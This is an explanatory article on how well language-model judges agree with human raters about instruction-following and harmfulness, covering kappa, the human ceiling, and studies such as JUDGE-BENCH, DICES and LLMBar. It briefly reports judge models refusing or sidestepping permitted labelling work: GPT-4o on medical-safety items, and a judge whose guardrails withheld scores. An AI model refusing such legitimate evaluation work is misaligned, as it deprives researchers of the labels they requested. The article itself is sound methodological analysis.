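# How well language-model judges agree with people on instruction-following and on harmfulness

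## The two judgments, the judges, and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to a written request) prompted to grade, compare or classify what another model wrote. Researchers use such judges because human readers are slow and have to be paid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges within five weeks. A person spending one minute on each verdict would need about 9,000 hours. Researchers who use these judges assume that they give roughly the labels careful people would give, which may be truer for some questions than for others. Two of the most common questions are whether a response did what the request asked and whether the response is harmful.

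### Three labels for one response

Suppose someone asks a model for an email that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a password, in at most 80 words and without the word "urgent". The model writes a convincing email of 120 words. Instruction-following is whether a response does what the instruction asks, including each stated constraint. The email fails because it exceeds the word limit. Harmfulness is whether a response contains or enables harm under some definition. The email is harmful because a fraudster could send it as it stands. Refusal, which is whether the response declines the request, is a separate label, and this response is not a refusal. Other replies to the same request can get different combinations of these labels.

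| Response | Follows the instruction | Harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing email, 120 words | No | Yes | No |
| Convincing email, 70 words, no "urgent" | Yes | Yes | No |
| One sentence that declines | No | No | Yes |
| 70-word notice warning customers about such emails | No | No | Depends on the definition |

The 70-word email scores best on instruction-following and is just as harmful as the long one, so a single grade for "quality" would hide what a safety team wants to know. Whether the warning notice is a refusal depends on the definition. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had their judge mark both declining and deflecting as refusals, so the notice would probably count. It would not count under a rule that requires an open "no". Their harm label, unsafe compliance, applies only when a response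 gives operationally useful harmful content, so it would not cover a vague or useless attempt at the email.

Judges given no definition of "safe" apply their own. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to assess the safety of responses to requests for automated decisions and for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the responses unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges interpreted "safe" more loosely. Neither interpretation is clearly wrong, because the question did not define the term.

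### Forms of judging

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between answers, uses this format. The verdict is only relative, so the judge can prefer one response even when both break the word limit or both are harmful. The verdict can also depend on the order of the responses. When Norman and colleagues swapped them, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, changed its verdict on about 19% of MT-Bench pairs, although its reliability over repeated runs was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge can therefore be consistent across runs and still have a systematic bias, so a study that reports only reliability has not shown that its judge agrees with people.

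A judge can also score a single answer, with or without a reference answer for comparison. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and had them award 0, 2 or 4 points for no, partial or exact alignment. They ran two prompts with the answers in different orders and averaged the results. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark answers to trivia questions as only "correct" or "incorrect".

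A constraint checklist breaks an instruction into yes-or-no requirements, which the judge marks one by one. The email request contains at least four: the email must pose as a bank, ask for a password, stay within 80 words, and avoid the word "urgent". The 120-word email meets three of them. One study might score it as 75%, while another might count it as a failure because it missed one. This choice affects all the figures calculated from these scores.

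Safety researchers use the same format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges answer yes or no on refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity for each response. Marking each criterion separately shows where agreement is weak. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users who show signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three judges agreed well with a human consensus overall (0.74 on Cohen's kappa, defined below). Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for whether the response embellishes to 0.97 for whether it lacks a referral.

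The last common form is a plain classification as safe or unsafe. A researcher can prompt a general model to make it, ideally with a safety policy, which is a written definition of harmful content for the judge to apply. The researcher can instead use a safety classifier, a model fine-tuned for this one task, such as Llama Guard. The two kinds of judge do not always choose from the same labels. On English requests for regulated advice and automated decisions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard labeled 64% safe, while Gemma 3 27B, a general model acting as judge, labeled only 13% safe. Part of that gap arises because Gemma had a third option, "dual-use", which it applied to 59% of the requests.

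### From percent agreement to kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to interpret, but it includes agreement by chance, so two raters who choose between two labels by flipping coins would still agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

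where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if each rater kept to their own rate of each label but handed the labels out at random. With two labels, if one rater calls a share *h* of responses harmful and the other a share *k*, then pₑ = *hk* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *k*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and it can fall below 0.

Take 1,000 responses on which two raters agree 90% of the time. Only the share that they call harmful differs between the columns below.

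| | Each calls 50% harmful | Each calls 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Both say harmless | 450 | 850 |
| They disagree | 100 | 100 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

For the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. When harmful responses are rare, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, because two raters who say "harmless" nine times in ten will usually agree regardless of what they read. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A judge that never flags anything agrees 90% of the time with a person who flags one response in ten, but its kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 90%.

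The real figures in Zhou and colleagues' study are much like those in the right-hand column. Two judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, labeled the same 250 responses for unsafe compliance. They agreed on 238 responses (95.2%), and kappa was 0.67. One judge called 21 responses unsafe and the other 19. These totals imply that both flagged 14 responses, both cleared 224, and they disagreed on 12. Chance alone would have produced 85.3% agreement. If each judge had called half the responses unsafe, the same 95.2% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. Because so few responses were labeled unsafe, kappa is also sensitive to a few disagreements. If each judge had flagged three more responses that the other cleared, agreement would have fallen to 92.8% and kappa to about 0.57.

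### What a low kappa on rare labels means

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether this behaviour is desirable. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog could be bred, and agreed on 53 (88%). Nearly all the verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, while keeping the 53 agreements, and kappa rose to 0.77.

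*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains why kappa can understate how well raters agree on rare categories. The formula assumes a kind of random guessing that raters do not do. If most cases really are negative, two experts may both label a case negative because they recognise that it is, yet the formula counts much of their agreement as chance.

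The complaint is partly fair, but the fall in kappa from 0.80 to 0.44 in the worked example reflects a difference that matters to users of the labels. When one rater calls a response harmful, the other confirms it in 450 of 500 cases in the balanced set but only 50 of 100 in the right-hand column. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each label, which makes this difference visible. For the label "harmful", the measure is twice the number of responses that both raters flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two raters. It is 0.90 in the balanced set, 0.50 in the other set, and 0.70 for the two judges of Zhou and colleagues. For the dogs' eyes, agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". These figures are more informative than kappa alone, and much more informative than the verbal grades often attached to it, since one published scale rates 0.18 as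 "slight" agreement and another as "poor".

Harmfulness labels are more likely to be unbalanced than instruction-following labels. Well-behaved models produce few harmful responses to ordinary requests, so a test set that reflects ordinary use will contain mostly harmless ones. Instruction-following labels can also be unbalanced, for instance when nearly every response meets an easy constraint.

### Alpha, correlation and precision

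Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to any number of raters, to items that some raters skipped, and to ordered scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 5. It is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is close to kappa. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge on MT-Bench, at 0.511, and its alpha was 0.506.

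Rare labels affect alpha in the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had each judge label the same responses in six languages and compared its labels across languages. For refusal in the regulated-advice set, Command A's labels matched 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. It had labelled almost every response "no refusal", so this test set cannot show whether it would recognise a refusal consistently, and neither figure is a usable grade for the judge.

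Rank correlation measures whether two raters put things in the same order. Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, is 1 when the orders are identical. Researchers often use it to check whether a judge ranks whole models in the same order as human graders do. A judge can do well on this while mislabeling many individual responses. Thakur and colleagues scored nine models on trivia questions and measured agreement on single answers with Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. As a judge, Mistral 7B reached a pi of only 0.66, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. A crude text search for the reference answer reached 0.64 and 0.99. If a judge is too strict with every model by about the same amount, the order stays the same. That is good enough for choosing between models, but of little use to someone deciding whether to release a particular response.

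Ordinary linear correlation also misses a constant difference between a judge's scores and people's. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points below the human raters. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

Precision and recall treat the human label as the truth. In harm judging, precision is the share of responses flagged by the judge that also have a human label of harmful, and recall is the share of responses with a human label of harmful that the judge flags. A false positive is a response that the judge flags as harmful but that has a human label of harmless. Unlike kappa, precision and recall together show whether the judge is too severe or too lenient.

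Precision also depends on how common harm is. For example, a judge might catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are harmful, it flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, so its precision is 95%. If only 50 are harmful, the same judge flags 45 correctly and about 48 wrongly, and its precision drops to 49%.

### The human ceiling

People disagree with each other, so a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. Researchers instead compare the judge's agreement with people to the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement among human raters on the same items. Despite the name, judges sometimes exceed this ceiling, often for a mundane reason.

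Most studies measure how often the judge agrees with the majority label of several people, but they compute the human ceiling from agreement between individuals. Suppose three people each label a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 68% of items (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). Their majority label is right about 90% of the time, because two correct people outvote one who is mistaken. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, agrees with the majority on about 74% of items. The judge is no more accurate than any of the three people, but its agreement figure is six points higher than theirs because the majority label contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels.

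In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found the pattern in real labels. They used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which five people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority and the majority of 20 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, which looks like human-level judging. The researchers then split the items by how much the people had agreed.

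| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model against human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than 80% agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model is ahead only where the people were split, and it falls behind on clear items, where its mistakes are hardest to excuse. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the 1.00 follows from how the researchers picked the items, and a sixth person would probably not have matched the other five every time either. But the overall 0.72 obscures errors on cases that people found easy. Elangovan and colleagues add that agreement statistics treat raters as interchangeable and their mistakes as random, while a model tends to repeat the same mistake.

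Han and colleagues avoid the mismatch. They compute kappa between the judge and each of three humans, average the three values, and compare the result with the average kappa between pairs of humans, which was 0.801. A few judges still scored slightly higher, up to 0.813. Because this comparison is like-for-like, a higher score does indicate that the judge is closer to the common view than a typical rater is, though not that the common view is right.

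### Why figures from different studies do not line up

Suppose one study reports that a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairwise comparisons of instruction-following, and another reports a kappa of 0.67 for harmfulness. Converting the percentage to a kappa requires knowing how often each label is used, and the result depends heavily on those rates. An agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.78 with three equally common labels, 0.70 with two equally common labels, and 0.17 if both raters use one of two labels only 10% of the time.

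Percent agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. *ContextAdapt (2026)* reports how often GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on whether an outcome was correct. Agreement fell from 90.8% on the main dataset to 83.7% on a secondary one, while kappa rose from 0.453 to 0.491.

The treatment of ties also affects how percentage agreement compares with kappa. Norman and colleagues write that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because three balanced labels would give the kappa of 0.78 above. Their percentage excludes every pair that the human raters called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes those pairs, so the two numbers seem to describe different sets of items. The order of answers within pairs can distort kappa even more. RewardBench, another collection of answer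 pairs, always puts the preferred answer first. The human label therefore never varies, and Norman and colleagues note that kappa is then 0 for every judge. After they shuffled the order, the judges scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

Kappas can't be compared safely either, even within one paper. Zhou and colleagues compared Claude with a human annotator on 185 responses and obtained a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance, versus 0.67 between Claude and GPT-4o. This difference doesn't show that Claude agrees more with people than with another model, because the human check used only one annotator and deliberately included extra unsafe responses, which tends to raise kappa.

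Measured agreement depends as much on the material being judged as on the statistic used. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o judged pairs of responses using the same prompt template throughout. Its kappa was 0.31 on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, 0.45 on MT-Bench and 0.75 on RewardBench. A study of instruction-following and a study of harmfulness could therefore differ this much because of their material, even if the judge handled both questions equally well.

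## Studies that test the same judges on both judgments

When researchers test the same judge on instruction-following and harmfulness, they remove one reason why figures from different studies are hard to compare. The texts and the people who label them usually still differ between the two judgments.

### The gap in JUDGE-BENCH

For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 existing data sets with human labels into JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 items, and had 11 language models label the items again. Most of the data sets concern other matters, such as grammar or translation, but one is about instruction-following and three are about toxicity or safety. If the instructions for the human labelers were available, the researchers used them as the judge's prompt and added an instruction to pick one of the permitted labels without explaining.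 They queried the proprietary models in June 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current judges, though the problems of interpretation would be the same with any judge.

The table gives the kappas for GPT-4o, which did best on instruction-following. Where the data allowed, the researchers computed the human ceiling as the average kappa between one rater's labels and the combined labels of all raters.

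| Data set | What people labeled | Labelers | GPT-4o's kappa | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which of two outputs follows the instruction | Experts | 0.84 | – |
| LLMBar, adversarial | The same | Experts | 0.58 | – |
| ToxicChat | Whether a user's prompt is toxic, and whether it is a jailbreak | Experts | 0.49 | – |
| Medical-safety | How serious a medical question is, and what kind of advice the answer gives | Experts | 0.01 | – |
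| DICES-350, expert labels | Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Experts | −0.20 | – |
| DICES-350, crowd labels | The same | Crowdworkers | −0.22 | 0.32 |
| DICES-990 | The same | Crowdworkers | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that models can be reliable judges of instruction-following, but list toxicity and safety among the properties on which models agree least with people. These findings suggest, but do not establish, that harm is harder to judge.

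But the results vary widely within instruction-following too. If each output in a pair is the right one about half the time, a kappa of 0.84 means agreement on 92% of pairs, and 0.58 means 79%. The adversarial pairs are harder because their makers designed the wrong output to fool a model judge. Mixtral 8x22B's kappa dropped from 0.72 on the natural pairs to 0.20 on the adversarial ones, and five of the 11 models fell below zero. Comparing only the adversarial pairs with ToxicChat would suggest that most of these models judge toxicity better than instruction-following.

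### What differs besides the question

Only one of the three safety data sets has labels for whether a response is harmful. ToxicChat's labels describe users' requests. Its score is also an average over two questions, and the spread the researchers report implies kappas of roughly 0.74 for one and 0.24 for the other. Medical-safety's labels for answers range from "Non-medical" to "Diagnosis/Treatment", and a judge could assign these correctly without deciding whether any answer would hurt a patient.

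Another problem with GPT-4o's score on Medical-safety is that the model gave a valid label only 35% of the time. Otherwise it tended to refuse, explain itself or offer help with the medical issue. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid answer with a random label so that every model had the same number of judgments. Random labels agree with people only by chance, so even if all of GPT-4o's valid answers had been right, its kappa could hardly have exceeded 0.35. The score therefore combines two different defects in a judge, failing to give a label and giving a wrong one.

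Random labels do not explain the whole result, however. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B gave valid labels for at least 96% of the medical items and still scored −0.03 and −0.02. On DICES, nearly all answers from the larger models were valid, so random labels had almost no effect on their scores.

The task format makes it easier for judges to agree with people on LLMBar than on DICES. In each LLMBar pair, exactly one output follows the instruction, so the judge only has to decide which output is better. On DICES, the judge labels a single reply, with "Unsure" as a third option. It must therefore decide how much risk is too much, which a pairwise comparison doesn't require.

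The judges also had less guidance on DICES than on LLMBar. The human guidelines were available for LLMBar but not for DICES or ToxicChat, so the researchers based their prompts for those two on the original papers' descriptions of the task. Their DICES prompt was short and did not explain safety at length, so the judges had to apply their own idea of it, as in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

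The human labels differ as well. An LLMBar item has an answer that experts can defend by pointing to the instruction, while DICES deliberately collects opinions from raters of varied backgrounds. Krippendorff's alpha among the crowdworkers is 0.14 on DICES-990 and 0.16 on DICES-350, and a judge as good as a typical rater would get a kappa of about 0.3. The fairest comparison would be how far judges are from a typical rater's level of agreement on each task, but this is unknown for instruction-following because JUDGE-BENCH has only one label per LLMBar item.

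### Why the DICES scores are below zero

Disagreement among people can pull a judge's kappa toward zero, but it does not explain scores below zero. On DICES-990, ten of the 11 models had negative scores and the other scored zero. On the crowd labels of DICES-350, nine of the 11 had negative scores. GPT-4o had the best scores on both parts of LLMBar and the lowest on all three sets of DICES labels, while several of the weakest models stayed near zero. Random error does not produce that pattern, because a model has to respond to some real feature of the conversations to disagree with people more often than chance.

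Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the negative kappa to the "Unsure" option. The models tended to answer "Unsure" or "Unsafe" rather than "Safe", which lowers raw agreement, but that tendency alone can't make kappa negative. Suppose people call 50 of 100 conversations safe and 50 unsafe, and a judge answers "unsafe" 50 times and "unsure" 50 times without regard to content. On average, 25 of its answers will match the human label. Observed and chance agreement are then both 25%, so kappa is 0.

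For kappa to reach −0.24 in this example, observed agreement has to fall to 7%. The judge would have to answer "unsafe" for 43 conversations that people call safe and for only 7 that people call unsafe. A general preference for cautious answers does not explain such a reversal.

A coding mistake would explain it, if someone swapped "safe" and "unsafe" while converting the data. Undoing the swap would give the judge in the example 43 agreements and a kappa of +0.24, close to the human ceiling of 0.27. Some other results fit this explanation. On the expert labels, Llama 3.1 70B scored −0.13 with the short prompt, −0.26 when it could reason before answering, and −0.36 with a prompt that explained safety more fully. Reasoning and a fuller explanation should normally improve agreement, unless the labels are reversed.

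A label swap explains one result less well. The researchers also gave the same model six labeled conversations as examples, and it scored −0.22. If those examples came from the swapped data, the model should have learned the swapped labels from them, at least a little. Bavaresco and colleagues do not report a swap, so it remains a conjecture. Until someone rules it out, the negative scores are poor evidence about how well models judge harm.

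### The same conversations, judged another way

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used the same DICES-350 conversations and found clearly positive agreement. The conversations come from crowdworkers asked to discuss sensitive topics with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Another 123 crowdworkers then rated the chatbot's last message in every conversation for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political stance and polarization. A message counts as unsafe if it fails any of these five criteria, so a harmless remark in favor of a political party would be "unsafe". Movva and colleagues counted "unsure" as safe and removed 11 raters who rarely agreed with the majority, leaving 112. Several of the removed raters had given nearly every conversation the same label.

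The researchers asked five models to rate each message from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe), with a prompt that named all five criteria. They correlated each model's ratings with the share of the 112 people who had called each message unsafe. To compare models with individual people, who had given only yes-or-no answers, they also converted the ratings to "safe" or "unsafe". The figures below use the converted ratings.

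| Rater | Correlation with the average of 112 people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating only | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, short analysis first | 0.51 |
| Median person | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, rating only | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, short analysis first | 0.59 |
| Average of three randomly chosen people | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's positive correlations make its negative kappas in JUDGE-BENCH hard to believe, because kappa and correlation always have the same sign when there are only two labels. The two studies used different prompts and treated "unsure" differently, and Movva and colleagues compared the model with the share of raters instead of a single combined label. Those differences could easily turn a moderate score into a low one, but it is hard to see how they could make it negative.

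GPT-4 agreed with the average rating better than 81% of the individual raters did. The comparison is like-for-like, but the standard is modest, since three randomly chosen raters together agree with the average better than GPT-4 does. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because Movva and colleagues had tried several prompts on DICES-990 and kept the ones that produced the best agreement with people. In those trials, adding example conversations to the prompt lowered agreement, so examples may be a poor way to teach a model these labels. That would weaken the one objection to the label-swap explanation above.

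Individual DICES raters disagree a lot, but their average rating is stable. When Movva and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. So if GPT-4 departs from the average, noise in the human labels is not the reason. A data set of opinions can still provide a reliable standard if it has enough raters. With only three raters per item, it would be hard to separate the judge's errors from chance differences between people.

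GPT-4 and the majority of raters disagreed on 48 of the 350 conversations, which implies agreement on about 86%. The disagreements follow a pattern:

- GPT-4 called 27 messages safe that most people called unsafe. In 17 of them the chatbot had given mild advice on a personal, medical, legal or financial matter. When a user confessed to an affair and asked what to do, the chatbot recommended "open and honest communication". About 77% of the raters called this unsafe, and GPT-4 gave it the safest possible rating.
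- GPT-4 called 21 messages unsafe that most people called safe. In 15 of them the chatbot had used a stereotype, often a flattering one, or had failed to object to a hateful remark. One user declared white people the best race, and the chatbot replied, "That's a bold statement." About 35% of the raters called the reply unsafe, and so did GPT-4.

In these cases the model and the people seem to have understood the messages equally well but applied different standards. Standards also differ between models. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to advice from a language model much as the DICES crowd did. The crowd may also have been strict because of the raters' guidelines, which the creators of DICES did not publish in full. A sentence about advice in those guidelines could account for many of the 17 cases. Movva and colleagues suggest that a revised prompt might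 bring GPT-4 closer to the raters, but they did not systematically test different definitions of safety.

An average rating can also hide differences between groups of people. Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of ten groups defined by race and gender. They found no group with which GPT-4 agreed significantly more or less than with a random set of raters of the same size. The test was weak because the groups were small; for Latina raters, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been compatible with chance. They also asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe. Its predictions were unrelated to the real differences, so a judge that matches the average rating can't be assumed to identify which groups' views differ from it.

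### A study in which instruction-following did worse

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They compared ways to steer a model, either to write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, or to avoid writing toxic text. The methods use prompts, further training, or changes to the model's internal activity while it writes. The judge, a medium-sized open model called OLMo2-32B, scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept was present, on fluency, and on whether the text followed the original instruction. For the toxicity experiments, it scored whether the steering had removed the toxicity.

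To check the judge against their own ratings, the researchers divided among themselves 1,200 texts from the concept experiments and 200 from the toxicity experiments. They scored each text using the judge's instructions, without knowing which method had produced it. The table reports a weighted kappa, which gives half credit when two scores on the 0-to-2 scale are one point apart. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

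| Criterion | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity removal | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0.856 |
| Concept present | 84% | 12% | 5% | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.620 |
| Instruction-following | 69% | 27% | 4% | 0.456 |

The weak result for instruction-following comes mostly from one kind of disagreement. In 176 texts, the judge gave a 2, for a strong relation to the instruction, and the human rater gave a 1, for a weak one. These texts make up more than half of the cases in which the two were one point apart. The researchers found a recurring pattern in them. For example, given the instruction "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief". The judge counted this as following the instruction, while the human raters thought the text only elaborated on the instruction's wording without carrying it out.

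Macocco and colleagues write that agreement on instruction-following is close to agreement on the other criteria once this mismatch is taken into account. The figures partly support this. If the 176 texts counted as agreements, judge and human would give the same score in 84% of cases, the same as for whether the concept is present, and kappa would rise to at most about 0.69. But the adjustment is generous, because setting aside the most common disagreement improves any agreement figure, and the researchers did not do the same for the other criteria. It also counts all 176 texts as agreements, though the recurring pattern covers only most of them.

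It is debatable whether the judge was wrong. The raters took "Explain a belief" to mean "choose a belief and explain it", but a definition is not an absurd reply. The other instructions, such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a story", were just as loose, and none set a word limit or a format. Instruction-following was therefore a vaguer question in this study than toxicity, which the researchers found simpler to rate. In JUDGE-BENCH, instruction-following was the clearer question, because an output either followed the instructions or didn't, while people disagreed about what counted as safe. In both studies, the judge agreed better with people on the question that people could answer more definitely.

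Lopsided scores lower kappa further, as rare harm labels do. Across the whole study, the judge gave 72% of texts the top score for instruction-following. The table shows a smaller example of this effect, where fluency and concept presence have almost the same rate of identical scores but their kappas differ by 0.16.

The human comparison is also limited because the raters were the paper's authors, who probably shared an idea of what the criteria meant. Their average weighted kappa was 0.82 on 30 texts that all of them rated, but this figure combines the criteria, so it doesn't show whether they agreed with each other on instruction-following any better than the judge agreed with them. The 200 toxicity texts are a small sample, and toxicity is narrower than harmfulness, since polite instructions for making a poison would be harmful but contain no toxic language.

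### Keeping the format the same

Neither study had people and judges answer both questions about the same responses. Macocco and colleagues tried to get instruction-following scores in the toxicity experiments, but the judge often returned none, which they attributed to its safety guardrails. This is a problem for any study that needs both labels for one response, because a cautious judge is most likely to give no score to the most harmful responses. If researchers then drop those responses, the sample looks easier than it was.

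BiGGen Bench, a test set for language models, removes some of the differences in format. According to *SPRI* (2025), every request has its own hand-written rubric that defines what a response must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. People scored the responses with the same rubric as the judge. Judges were more accurate with these rubrics than with general criteria or criteria written for a whole domain. With this design, low agreement on one kind of request can't be due to a different scale or missing guidelines, as it can with DICES. Some requests will still have clearer answers than others, so researchers would also need several human scores per response to know how much agreement to expect.

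Even with identical formats, a judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) gives the example of a data set in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology such as "I am sorry". A judge that only associates apologies with safety would do well on it, so high agreement would not show that a judge recognises harmful content. LLMBar's adversarial pairs guard against such shortcuts for instruction-following, because the output that looks better on the surface is the wrong one. None of the safety sets in JUDGE-BENCH has a comparable subset designed to mislead the judge, so there is no harm score to compare with GPT-4o's 0.58.

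## Judges of instruction-following tested against human labels

The best-known figure on LLM judges is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time. It comes from a test of general preference, in which following the instruction is one of several things that can make an answer better. Researchers have since built tests of instruction-following itself, and on the hardest ones the best judges still do worse than people.

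### MT-Bench and the treatment of ties

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and math. In one example, the user requests a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, with ties allowed. GPT-4 also judged the answers, reading each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its choice changed.

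They also took about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The table shows how often two raters gave the same verdict. The MT-Bench rows cover only answers to the first question.

| Raters | Agreement with ties | Votes | Agreement without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
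| MT-Bench: two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| Arena: GPT-4 and a person | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 and a person | 54% | 3,061 | 83% | 1,567 |
| Arena: Claude and a person | 53% | 3,062 | 84% | 1,475 |

The study compares GPT-4 with individual people rather than with their majority vote, so its agreement rate is directly comparable to the rate between two people. In the well-known result, GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time and people agree with each other 81% of the time, but this leaves out about a third of the votes, those involving ties. With ties included, GPT-4's lead shrinks to three points, and on the follow-up answers two people agree slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a person do (66%). Raters differ most on ties. By the study's counts, when at least one of two raters called a tie, both did in only about 30% of cases, whether the pair was GPT-4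 and a person or two people.

Dropping ties also inflates the agreement rate of a judge that often gives unstable verdicts. In the Arena data, GPT-3.5 and Claude trailed GPT-4 by 10 and 11 points with ties included, but by only 4 and 3 points without them, because dropping ties removed more of their difficult pairs.

A judge that rarely declares a tie has to pick winners on close pairs, which can lower its agreement with people. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn pairs ties. When both it and the human voter chose a winner, they agreed 2,298 times and disagreed 1,102 times, for 68% agreement. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is a worse judge than GPT-4, which reached 87%, because the method of Zheng and colleagues would have removed those close pairs and the models being compared may have been closer in quality.

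On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose with the quality gap between the two models being compared, from 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, so many of the comparisons were easy.

Researchers still use this study's human agreement figures of 63% and 81% as a reference point for their own judges, as in *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots. But those figures hold only for the items in the study, and people may agree more or less about emotional support than about math and travel blogs.

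MT-Bench is also weak evidence about instruction-following. High agreement on it shows that GPT-4 prefers the same responses as people, but is little evidence of whether it notices a broken constraint. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their labels merge accuracy, relevance, creativity and other qualities into one verdict. If a blog post has to be rewritten so that every sentence starts with a given letter, a version that breaks the rule once could still win because it is livelier. Many of the disagreements also seem to have been matters of taste. When the researchers showed people a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, people called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

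### LLMBar: pairs with a right answer

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that labels on which people agree only 63% of the time are a poor standard for a judge. They exaggerated the problem by comparing the 63% with a chance level of 50%. The 63% includes ties, so chance is 33%, and the fair figure to compare with 50% is the 81% agreement on two-way choices. Their main point still holds, because a person who prefers the longer of two equally good answers has not shown that the other one is wrong.

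LLMBar is the source of the instruction-following items in JUDGE-BENCH. For its 100 natural pairs, its developers took examples from existing preference data and edited or discarded them until one output in each pair was objectively better. For the largest group of its 319 adversarial pairs, they took an instruction and searched the same data set for a similar one that asked for something else. They then paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a better-written answer to the other one, so the output that addresses the original instruction is the less polished of the two.

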